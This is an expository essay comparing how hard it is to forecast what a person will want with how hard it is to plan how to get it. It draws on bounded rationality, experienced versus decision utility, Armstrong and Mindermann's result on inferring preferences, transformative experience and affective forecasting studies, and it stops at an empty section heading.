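# Predicting what people will want, compared with planning how to get it

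## Guessing consequences and guessing future wants

Preference prediction means forecasting what a particular person will want later or in a new situation. Economists and psychologists study it because most decisions with delayed effects depend on it, and AI researchers have taken it up because they build systems meant to act on people's behalf. Planning, by contrast, means finding actions that bring about an outcome whose value is already settled. Helping someone over time usually requires both.

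Suppose a woman books an expensive holiday for a friend, a year ahead, as a present. She must know what the flights cost, whether his passport will still be valid, when the rainy season starts and how much she would lose by cancelling. She can look most of this up. For the rest, such as the weather on a given day, she can use records from past years. She will also discover some of her mistakes in time to fix them, for example if the hotel replies that it has no rooms that week.

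To choose the holiday, she must also know whether her friend will prefer a week of walking in the mountains or a week by the sea next July. She can't look that up in a timetable. She can ask him, and she probably should, but his answer will also be a guess because next July is a year away for him too.

The holiday can therefore go wrong in two ways. A landslide may close the mountain railway, in which case she misjudged what her booking would bring about. Or the trip may go as planned, but her friend, after an exhausting spring, would much rather be on a beach. If he hurts his knee in May, the injury is an event in the world, like the landslide, but whether he then wants to cancel or to go anyway and sit on the terrace is a matter of preference. People often change their minds because their circumstances change, so predicting what someone will want may also require predicting what will happen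 to them.

### March's statement of the problem

The organisation theorist James March gave the distinction its best-known form. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), he wrote that rational choice involves "a guess about uncertain future consequences and a guess about uncertain future preferences". He noted that over some twenty years of behavioural studies, theorists had revised their account of how people guess at consequences, under the name of bounded rationality. They had only recently given the guess about preferences the same attention.

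The starting point of bounded rationality helps to explain the lag. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955, reprinted in 2010), Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone who knows the relevant facts about his surroundings, can compute which action serves him best, and has a well-organised and stable system of preferences. Simon proposed to replace him with someone more like a real organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* quotes a passage as the programme's broad statement, in which Simon names two limits, on access to information and on the capacity to compute. Both affect how well someone can work out what an action will lead to. A traveller with only those limits might compare five hotels instead of five hundred and still know what makes a hotel good.

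March began the essay, which a 1988 collection reprinted, with a student's question about whether the practical procedures of decision theory might make people's actual decisions worse. He replied that the case for the procedures rested mainly on clients' willingness to pay for them and on theorems proving them superior "if the situations are correctly specified and the procedures correctly applied". That condition matters here because a full specification of the situation includes what the person will value when the results arrive. If that part is wrong, a better procedure will more reliably choose a holiday the person won't want. Programmers make the same division between specifying wants and planning when they give a planning system a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and stands in for what someone wants. The system can search very well for high-scoring actions without checking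 whether the scores are right.

In *Wouldn't It Be Nice?*, Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) credited March and went further, arguing that all decisions involve predictions of future tastes or feelings. Their examples are marriage, which rests on a prediction of one's long-term feelings towards a spouse, returning to university for an advanced degree, and buying a car. "All" is probably too strong, or at least, the prediction matters little when choosing between two cups of tea already on the table. *Predicting Hunger* (1998) makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept: people have to predict their preferences when a choice will take effect only later. The easiest way, according to the paper, is to start from one's present desires and adjust for whatever one expects to change. This works perfectly to the extent that tastes are stable. The woman booking the holiday could likewise assume that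 because her friend likes walking now, he will like it in July, and she would often be right.

### What "want" can mean

A want, or preference, is one person's ranking of outcomes at one time. The person's choices, reports of feeling and considered judgements can each indicate this ranking, but they do not always agree.

Two of the three have standard names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and economists infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Both terms come from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which notes that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and that economists gradually adopted the meaning based on choice. They justified this by arguing that nobody can observe another person's feelings, and that nobody needs to, since a rational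 person who wants to feel good will choose accordingly.

Kahneman and colleagues answer the second reason with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters and uses either. His decision utility for the two is equal, even though his experienced utility is much lower with the left one. Someone who studied only his choices would therefore never learn that the left toaster hurts him.

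People can want and pursue things that they don't endorse on reflection. Loewenstein (1996) observed in *Out of Control* that people often knowingly act against their own interest and feel "out of control" as they do it. Relapse into drug use is the standard example. In *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered "Wanting"*, Berridge and Aldridge (2009) examine how a sight, sound or smell associated with a past reward can trigger a sudden urge to pursue it, and sometimes a decision to do so. They distinguish the weight of the reward at that moment from the pleasure the person expects and the pleasure that follows.

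The friend on holiday is a milder example. He gave up smoking in January, but in July, among smokers on a hotel terrace, he accepted a cigarette. It tasted stale and made him dizzy, and the next morning he said he wished he had refused. He wanted the cigarette in the sense that he chose it, but not in the sense that he enjoyed it or thought it a good idea afterwards. If it had been delicious, he would have enjoyed it but might still have regretted it. So if the woman who booked the trip had asked herself a year earlier whether he would "want" a hotel with a smoking terrace, she would have needed to decide which sense she meant before the question had a single answer.

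Her decision is partly a moral one, and measurement will not settle it. Kahneman and colleagues apply their feeling-based standard only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as what matters. They ask whether anyone should respect the amnesic's indifference between the toasters, but they do not conclude that someone should make his choices for him. They criticize one argument against interference, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it make a sounder case against interference.

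Feelings also have to be added up somehow, since a holiday lasts longer than an instant. The basic measure in their theory is instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a moment, with a natural zero where the moment is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then impose three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged.
- Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total.
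- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These conditions, together with some technical assumptions, hold exactly when the total is an integral over time, U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. If equal steps on the feeling scale represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the total is the integral of u(t).

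If the friend rates his days from −10 to 10, five days at 6 total 30. Adding two duller days at 2 raises the total to 34, so the longer trip is better by that measure. He may not remember it as better, though, because remembered utility, his judgment when he looks back, need not equal the sum. He may well rely on that memory when he books again. A forecast that he "will enjoy it" could correctly predict how he rates each day but still be wrong about how he remembers the trip.

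### How to score a forecast

In psychology, an affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel. Psychologists usually test a forecast by asking people to rate how they expect to feel and, later, how they actually feel on the same scale. They can compare the two ratings in more than one way.

Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the level the person later reports, and relative accuracy is whether higher forecasts go with higher reports. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with one person on a 100-point scale. She forecasts a positive feeling of 80 and later reports 60, so she overestimated by 20 points. If her usual level is 50, she was still right that the day would be better than most.

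The two measures can diverge completely over several days. In this invented example, two forecasters predict how the friend will feel on each day of a working week.

| | What he reports | Optimist's forecast | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Wednesday | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Thursday | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Friday | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Average size of error | | 20 | 12 |

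The optimist's forecasts are 20 points too high every day, but they rank the days perfectly. The flat forecaster gets the weekly average exactly right and has the smaller error on a typical day, but predicts the same number for every day. The optimist's forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing a day to take the friend out to dinner.

Errors of level cancel out only if they affect every option equally. Suppose the woman forecasts 80 for her friend on the trip and 65 for him at home, but the true figures would be 60 and 65. She overrates only the trip, by 20 points, so she wrongly ranks it above home. If she had also overrated home by 20 points, her forecasts would have been 80 and 85, and she would not have paid for the trip. The impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings, can cause this kind of mistake because people may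 overrate the effect of an event without making the same error about carrying on as usual.

Relative accuracy can be measured across people or within one person. Across people, it is high when those who forecast more positive feelings than others also report more positive feelings later. Within one person, it is high when that person's better-than-usual forecasts precede better-than-usual days. A forecaster who knows only that the friend is cheerful and his brother gloomy will score well across people but can't predict whether the friend will feel better than usual on Wednesday. Someone trying to help one person mostly needs accuracy within that person.

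Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If someone answers twenty questions today and repeats sixteen of those answers two weeks later, his consistency is 80 per cent. Researchers need this figure to judge, for instance, a digital twin, which is a language model that is given one person's past answers and has to respond as that person would. A twin that matches fourteen of the twenty later answers scores 70 per cent, which looks rather good compared with the person's own 80 per cent, though mediocre compared with a perfect score.

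The figure is a rough benchmark, and a forecaster can exceed it. If someone answers a question at random, saying yes nine times in ten, two of his answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. The time between the two answers also matters. A different answer after two weeks may be carelessness, but after five years it may be a real change in what he wants, which a forecaster should have foreseen.

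All these scores depend on people's reports of their feelings, and Loewenstein and Schkade list several ways those reports can mislead. People may start to use a scale differently. For example, new parents who have felt higher highs and lower lows than before may no longer mean by 70 what they meant before the birth. Making a forecast can also change the later feeling, either by raising hopes that are then disappointed or by becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some people may also just repeat their old forecast to avoid the effort of working out how they feel.

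A researcher can avoid these problems by taking forecasts from one group and reports from another. But then nobody supplies both numbers, so the researcher can't measure individual errors or relative accuracy. Loewenstein and Schkade favour a compromise in which half the participants forecast and everyone reports. Even then, a calm person may write down the right number for a pain or a craving without grasping what it will be like.

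### What would make one guess harder than the other

Forecasts of consequences and forecasts of wants are not measured in the same units, so comparing them takes some care. A year ahead, the woman cannot know whether it will rain on 14 July, but she can be nearly certain that her friend will prefer not to be soaked. One workable comparison is to ask how much better the trip would have gone if she had known the truth about one matter and guessed the other as before. Suppose her friend rates the trip she booked at 55. If she had foreseen the weather, she would have picked another week and he would have rated the trip 60. If she had foreseen what he would want, she would have picked the sea and he would have rated it 75. Not knowing the weather therefore lowered his rating by 5 points, and not knowing his wants lowered it by 20. With other options or another friend, the weather could easily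 have mattered more.

People may not be generally bad at predicting what they will want. Loewenstein and Schkade, who wrote about errors in such predictions, took it as beyond doubt that the great majority are reasonably accurate. People know, for example, that they will feel bad if they lose a job or fail an exam. Their exceptions include shopping for food on an empty stomach, professing love in a moment of lust, and deciding in winter to spend a summer holiday in the south. Each time, the person chooses in one state and lives with the result in another, and this is when a forecast based on present desires needs the most adjustment.

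When is it harder to predict what someone will want than to predict what an action will cause, and does the answer depend on whether the person themselves, someone else, or a machine is making the prediction?

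## Arguments that wants are harder to forecast than plans are to make

Four arguments support the view that forecasting what people will want is harder than planning how to get it. Someone can accept one and reject the rest. Some apply mainly to an outside helper, while others apply just as much to a person choosing for herself.

### Feedback comes late, once, and for one option only

Someone planning for a fixed goal can find many mistakes before acting. If the woman booking the holiday sees that her friend would have only four minutes to change platforms, she can choose an earlier train. Anyone else who can read a timetable can also check her work.

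She can't check in the same way whether he will enjoy the mountains more than the sea. She gets evidence only when he is there, a year after the forecast and long after she paid. He takes one trip, so she gets one result. If he rates the week at 55 out of 100, she still doesn't know whether she chose badly, because nobody knows how he would have rated the sea. A missed train has an obvious cause, but a mediocre week could be due to the mountains, the hotel, the company or his mood.

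The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes choices where this problem is most serious, such as joining the military, emigrating or having a child. People may get only one chance to make them and often can't undo them. Those who decline never find out what they missed. Paul contrasts these choices with trying a new food, where someone who dislikes it can move on.

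That contrast also limits the argument. A person who buys lunch every working day tests some 250 forecasts a year and soon learns what she likes. The trouble therefore comes from rare and lasting choices, and some plans are rare and lasting too. Engineers who build a probe to land on a distant moon get one landing, years later, though they can test the parachute and the engine separately beforehand. People can sometimes test their wants in a similar way. The friend could go walking for a weekend in autumn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested easing into marriage by moving in together first. These trials are only rough guides to a week of walking or thirty years of marriage.

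Other people's experience can also indicate what the option not taken would have been like. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) makes this point about parenthood, and adds that parents face the decision again with a second and a third child, when they know much more. But comparing people who chose differently gives only an average. If 60 of 100 similar travellers prefer the mountains, the woman still has to guess whether her friend is one of the 60.

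### What behaviour leaves open

Even watching what someone does, the obvious way to find out what he wants, can leave the answer unclear. A man who eats dessert every evening may want dessert, or he may want to lose weight but give in whenever dessert is offered.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot decide between such readings. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a technique by which an AI system infers a reward function from what people do. Their model has three parts:

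- A policy, π, gives the action that the person takes in every situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, is the person's decision procedure, including all of his biases. It turns a reward function into a policy.

The observer tries to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the man's policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she knows this policy perfectly. She can predict everything he will do, so she would learn nothing more by watching him longer.

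Even then, every reward function fits π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. The table applies this to the man with the dessert, who eats it in every row. The numbers in the last row are invented.

| | Value of eating | Value of refusing | How he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher value |
| Hates it | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower value |
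| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the values are |
| Gives in | 0.3 | 0.5 | Adds 0.4 to anything sweet in sight, then takes the higher |

The right help differs between the rows. A host should offer more dessert to the man who enjoys it, but keep the trolley away from the man who gives in to temptation.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits the man's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the first three rows consist of the behaviour plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both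 the planner and the reward function also turns any fitting pair into another one, and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a man who loves dessert from one who hates it and reliably does what he hates.

These results hold for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the true pair first.

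Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with argument. The fourth row already needs an extra number and a rule for when to apply it, and a full account of a real person would need many more of both. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of that effect for this person and every product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change his mind about it.

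An assistant that misreads what a person wants could fall far short of the best it could have done. This shortfall is called regret, and Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about it from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. Observing the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

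Yet people judge each other's wants all day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One might be that a man who says he regrets the dessert usually does. Without some such assumption, his statement is only more behaviour for the planner to produce. With one, inference can start, and AI researchers have had some success by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips, or that they give too much weight to the near future.

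Unlike a mistake in ordinary forecasting, a mistake about what someone wants can be impossible to detect from what they do. If the woman believes that a train runs on Sundays and it doesn't, someone on the platform will discover her mistake. But if she assumes the man loves dessert when he hates it, and explains his behavior by adjusting her account of how he makes decisions, nothing he does can prove her wrong.

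This matters less to forecasters who only need to predict behavior. A restaurant ordering desserts needs to know only what people will eat, which the theorem assumes is known perfectly. A helper who cares about what the man enjoys, or would approve of on reflection, needs to know more than what he will do. The man has evidence that no observer has, since he can notice whether he is enjoying something.

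### Wants that form when someone asks

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the true reward function as something that exists but is hard to find. Some psychologists doubt that it exists. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering a question about them, and that a different question can produce a different preference.

The best-known evidence comes from bets. In a study on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

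- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets pay 9 chips on average. Each gambler first chose one of them, and later named the lowest price at which he would sell each. The gamblers chose the safe bet and the long shot about equally often. But among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, which they had turned down.

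Slovic favours the explanation that people give more weight to information in the same form as the answer. When asked for a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The effect also occurs without risk. In another experiment, 74 per cent of participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, yet participants put a higher price on the later payment 75 per cent of the time.

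The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but the reversals still appeared in their own study. Later researchers did eliminate them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone choosing a career or a house gets very little of any of these. It is also unclear whether the penalties helped people discover what they wanted or only taught them to give consistent answers.

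This doesn't quite make wants unpredictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they looked for them, so a forecaster who knows how someone will put the question can do quite well. But she can't learn from the forecast which answer to act on, because the answers, unlike a train's arrival time, depend on how the question is put. If the friend would choose the mountains but offer to pay more for the sea, the woman may foresee both responses correctly and still not know which holiday to book.

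The bets were unfamiliar, though, and equally good on average, so the way the question was asked could easily change the answer. Rewording a question is unlikely to make many people prefer a broken leg to a holiday. Constructing preferences probably matters most when the options are new to the person, or good in different ways that the person has never had to weigh against each other.

### Experiences that change what a person values

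Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child on the basis of what they think it will be like. She starts from the standard model of rational choice, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies them, and takes the act with the highest expected value. The figures can be rough, but she claims that a childless person can't supply even a rough value for being a parent.

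To explain why, she uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary also can't know whether red will delight or terrify her, so she has no basis for valuing the experience. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could only learn by having it, and personally transformative if it also changes their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is both for most people.

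Paul thinks special rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. A cautious person might pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but that still requires knowing how bad the outcomes are. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes this missing knowledge as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value". People can avoid the problem by deciding on other grounds, as they did when they had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm.

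Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, thinks people can know a good deal about parenthood in advance. She had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby, and loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. She also distinguishes not knowing what will happen from not knowing what it would be like. A woman may not know whether her baby will sleep or whether she will suffer postnatal depression, but she can know roughly what each would be like and find out how likely each is.

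Even someone who can't imagine an experience may be able to judge its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, describe a funfair with a free Mystery Closet that offers an experience Mary has never had. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what is inside, but she has excellent reason to go in. In another, simplified example, half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, so Mary should give each result a probability of one half and decide whether to take the risk.

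This seems a good answer to the claim that she can't rationally assign any value at all. It gives less reason to think her estimate would be accurate, because parenthood is more like the durian than the closet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses invented figures to describe a further difficulty, raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss. In the example, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or isn't sure, can't assume she has a 50 per cent chance of finding childbirth miraculous. With parenthood, people may not know which of their traits put them in a group whose experience differs from the average.

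Testimony can also mislead because it comes from people whom the experience has already changed. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but the bite may have distorted their desires. In Harman's more ordinary example, parents may reasonably be glad they had a child they love even if their lives would have gone better without one, so their being glad doesn't show that having the child made their lives better. Harman still thinks people can usually rely on such testimony if they ask what it is based on.

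Paul objects to replacing one's own view with statistics. Several studies she cites found that parents were no more satisfied than people without children, though she calls the evidence mixed. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, staying childless because of the averages. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own preferences should count for nothing. But a careful forecaster would take them into account by looking at people who resemble Sally, including people who had longed for children beforehand. Paul replied that research couldn't yet support such individual forecasts. If that is the whole problem, better data would reduce it, though she suspects that data would help only up to a point.

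Her own proposal, in a 2014 book, is to choose for the sake of discovery. A person asks whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she will become, instead of predicting whether she will like it. She can answer that from what she wants now. Critics say that having a baby in order to find something out fails to consider the baby. The proposal is also of little use to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as the army and parenthood, since both offer discoveries. It lets a person choose without a forecast, but it doesn't make forecasting easier.

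Even someone who could foresee everything, including her new preferences, would have to decide which preferences count, those she has now or those she will have. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weights to a person's past, present and future values, and weighting possible future preferences by how likely they are. Paul objects that this treats a future self like another person. His proposal also requires a common scale for comparing how strongly the earlier and later selves care.

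### What the uncertainty costs

If we accept that scale and count only what the friend will want when the result arrives, the loss from not knowing is easy to calculate. Suppose the mountains are worth 10 to the friend today and the sea is worth 6, with a 0.4 probability that the two values will have swapped by July.

| | Values stay (0.6) | Values swap (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
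| Book B | 6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Know which he will prefer | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The woman should book the mountains. If everything goes to plan, the trip is worth 8.4 on average, which is 1.6 less than if she had known what he would want. Better planning of the mountain trip, such as finding a faster train, can't recover the 1.6, because that loss comes from the chance that he would rather be on a beach.

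If the plan succeeds only nine times in ten, and a failed trip is worth nothing, the average falls to 7.56. Making the plan certain to succeed would raise it back to 8.4, a gain of 0.84. A perfect forecast, with the plan still failing one time in ten, would raise it to 9, a gain of 1.44.

These figures depend heavily on the starting values of s, the plan's chance of success, and q, the chance of a swap. If q is at most one half, a perfect forecast adds s × 4q and a perfect plan adds (1 − s) × (10 − 4q).

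| Plan succeeds | Chance of a swap | Gain from a perfect forecast | Gain from a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.20 |

With a 0.4 chance of a swap, the two gains are equal when the plan succeeds 84 per cent of the time. Below that, the woman would do better to work on the plan. A swap would cause no loss if she were certain of it, because she would book the sea and he would get his 10. The loss is greatest, at 2 points, when the chance of a swap is 0.5.

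The calculation also assumes that she must commit to one option now. She might instead pay to keep both open until July. Or she could try to talk him into preferring the mountains, which would be a more questionable way to close the gap.

### Stable tastes, easy wants and hard plans

The swap in the example is a change of taste, and some economists deny that tastes change in this way. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or skills.

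They do this by treating people as producers of the things they enjoy. A listener produces "music appreciation" from his time and his "music capital", the ability to enjoy music that he has built up through education and earlier listening. As this capital grows, each unit of appreciation takes him less time, so he consumes more of it even though his underlying taste for it stays the same. With heroin, euphoria today reduces the capacity for euphoria later, so each unit takes more and more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only slightly as a result, he will take more heroin while getting less euphoria from it.

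If this is right, the guess about future wants becomes another guess about circumstances. To forecast whether the friend will enjoy opera in ten years, the woman should estimate how much of it he will have heard by then. If he hurts his knee and no longer wants to walk in the mountains, he still likes a pleasant week outdoors as much as before, but walking has become a poor way to get one.

But she doesn't recover the 1.6 points by describing the change differently. If nobody could have foreseen the injury, she books the same trip and loses the same amount. Stigler and Becker's approach helps her when the circumstance, such as the condition of a knee, is easier to observe than the taste. Music capital is hard to observe, so she would probably have to judge it from how much he seems to enjoy music.

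Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They aim to explain widespread or persistent behaviour, and they would welcome an account of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is roughly what a person's helper needs to know. There is also evidence against their claim that tastes are much the same in everyone. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues ran a field experiment within Stigler and Becker's framework (*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, 2014), using attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence as indicators of preference. They found considerable differences between people at a single point in time. Stigler and Becker could reply that these people had different histories, but a forecaster would then need to know those histories.

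A simpler objection is that many wants are easy to foresee. Most people have never experienced torture or a year in solitary confinement, but Dougherty and colleagues observe that they can still tell they would hate either one. Similarly, a nurse can be almost certain that a patient waking from surgery will want relief from pain, and the difficult part is choosing the drug and the dose.

Planning can be extremely hard even when the goal is certain. Doctors know that most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer want to live, but usually can't save them. Checking a plan is also less conclusive than the example of the train suggests. A courier with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion different orders. She can easily add up the length of any one route, but that doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. And checking a plan on paper can't reveal problems missing from the information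 used, such as a future landslide that isn't in the train timetable.

Some of the difficulty of planning also comes from having to predict what other people will want. Someone who has to sell a house by June has a fixed goal, but the plan depends on what buyers will want in May. In such cases, comparing planning with forecasting wants partly means comparing forecasts of other people's wants with forecasts of one person's own.

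### When the asymmetry holds

Forecasting the want is most likely to be the harder part of helping someone under these conditions:

- The plan already works most of the time, so that little remains to gain from improving it.
- The person's ranking may well reverse, the helper can't tell whether it will, and the options differ enough for a reversal to matter.
- The person has to commit before finding out, and can't cheaply switch afterwards.
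- Neither he nor people much like him have faced the choice often enough for anyone to learn from the results.
- The helper cares about what he will feel or approve of, but has little to go on except what he does.

The last condition applies only to outside helpers, human or machine. The others can also hold for people choosing for themselves, though not all of them have to hold at once. A couple deciding whether to retire to a village abroad can hire a competent removal firm, but they can't be sure they will still like the quiet after three winters. By contrast, a patient about to have a tooth drilled obviously wants to avoid pain, and the dentist's only difficulty is giving the anaesthetic.

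## Experiments on how people expect to feel and how they then feel

Psychologists have measured how well people predict their own feelings. This is close to the question of how badly people misjudge what they will want, which arguments alone can't settle.

Researchers usually pick an upcoming event, such as an election or an exam, and compare how happy people expect to be some time afterwards with how happy they then say they are. For events that few people will go through soon, they compare forecasts from people who haven't had the experience with reports from people who have.

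Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, split a forecast of one's own feelings into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be, and how long it will last. People predict the first two well.

### Good or bad, and which emotion

In one experiment by Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues, some college students competed for a hypothetical date and others only imagined competing. Every student who imagined the contest expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing. Among the students who competed, the winners were in a better mood, on average, than the losers.

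People also tend to predict correctly which emotion they will feel. Robinson and Clore gave people written descriptions of pictures and asked them to predict their reactions on 20 emotion scales. They expected a snarling wolf to frighten them more than a kissing couple, and a filthy toilet to disgust them more than the wolf. A separate group who saw the pictures reacted the same way.

People find it harder to predict their feelings in complicated social situations. Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to women and asked how they would feel if the interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. The women mostly predicted anger and very little fear. When the researchers had an interviewer ask other women the same questions, the main reaction was fear, and relatively few reported anger.

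Distance in time may also make forecasts too simple. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope asked students to imagine a good day. The students included a few annoyances, such as a chemistry test, when the day was tomorrow, but imagined a day a year away as good from morning to night. The woman booking a holiday for next July may likewise picture the view from the summit but not the blisters.

People are better at predicting what kind of feeling an experience will give them than how intense it will be or how long it will last. For many decisions, such as choosing a massage over a beating, knowing the kind of feeling is enough. But someone choosing between two pleasant holidays, or deciding how much to pay for one, also needs to predict the intensity and duration of the pleasure.

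### Breakups, tenure and a governor's election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared how people expected to feel after several dreaded or hoped-for events with how people reported feeling afterward. In each of the first three studies, people rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

The first study used answers from 532 students at the University of Texas. Those who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. In the second study, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. Former assistant professors whose tenure had already been decided rated how happy they were.

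| | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Recent breakup | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Refused tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Won tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Refused tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Won tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |

Students expected a breakup to make them much less happy, but those who had recently had one were about as happy as those who never had. Students' forecasts about new relationships were almost exactly right. Professors overestimated how unhappy they would be in the first five years after being denied tenure, and how happy they would be in the first five years after getting it. Their forecasts for the following five years were about right.

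In these comparisons, the people who forecast their feelings were not the people who reported them, a weakness Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. Students who would have taken a breakup very badly may have avoided one, and so never joined the group that reported. The tenure figures also rest on very few people, since only seven respondents had been refused tenure in the previous five years.

For the third study, the researchers followed the same people through an event that none of them could control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result. They expected it to fall to 4.07, but a month later it was 5.33. Bush's supporters expected 4.90 and reported 4.40, a difference that could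 be due to chance in such a small group.

Across the three studies, people overestimated the effect of bad events much more than the effect of good ones. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

Gilbert and colleagues first called this error a durability bias, because they thought people overestimated how long their feelings would last. Wilson and Gilbert later preferred "impact bias", since a single rating can't show whether people misjudged how strong a feeling would be or how long it would last. If a football fan predicts that he will rate his happiness 8 the day after a win, and then rates it 6, he may never have been as happy as he expected, or he may have been that happy at the final whistle but the feeling faded faster than he expected.

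They argue that in most cases it doesn't matter which of these happened. But it would matter to someone buying him a present, because an hour of great joy may justify a match ticket but not a house near the stadium. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists errors about intensity and duration separately. It also lists the opposite error, future anhedonia, which is the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now.

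### Why people expect too much

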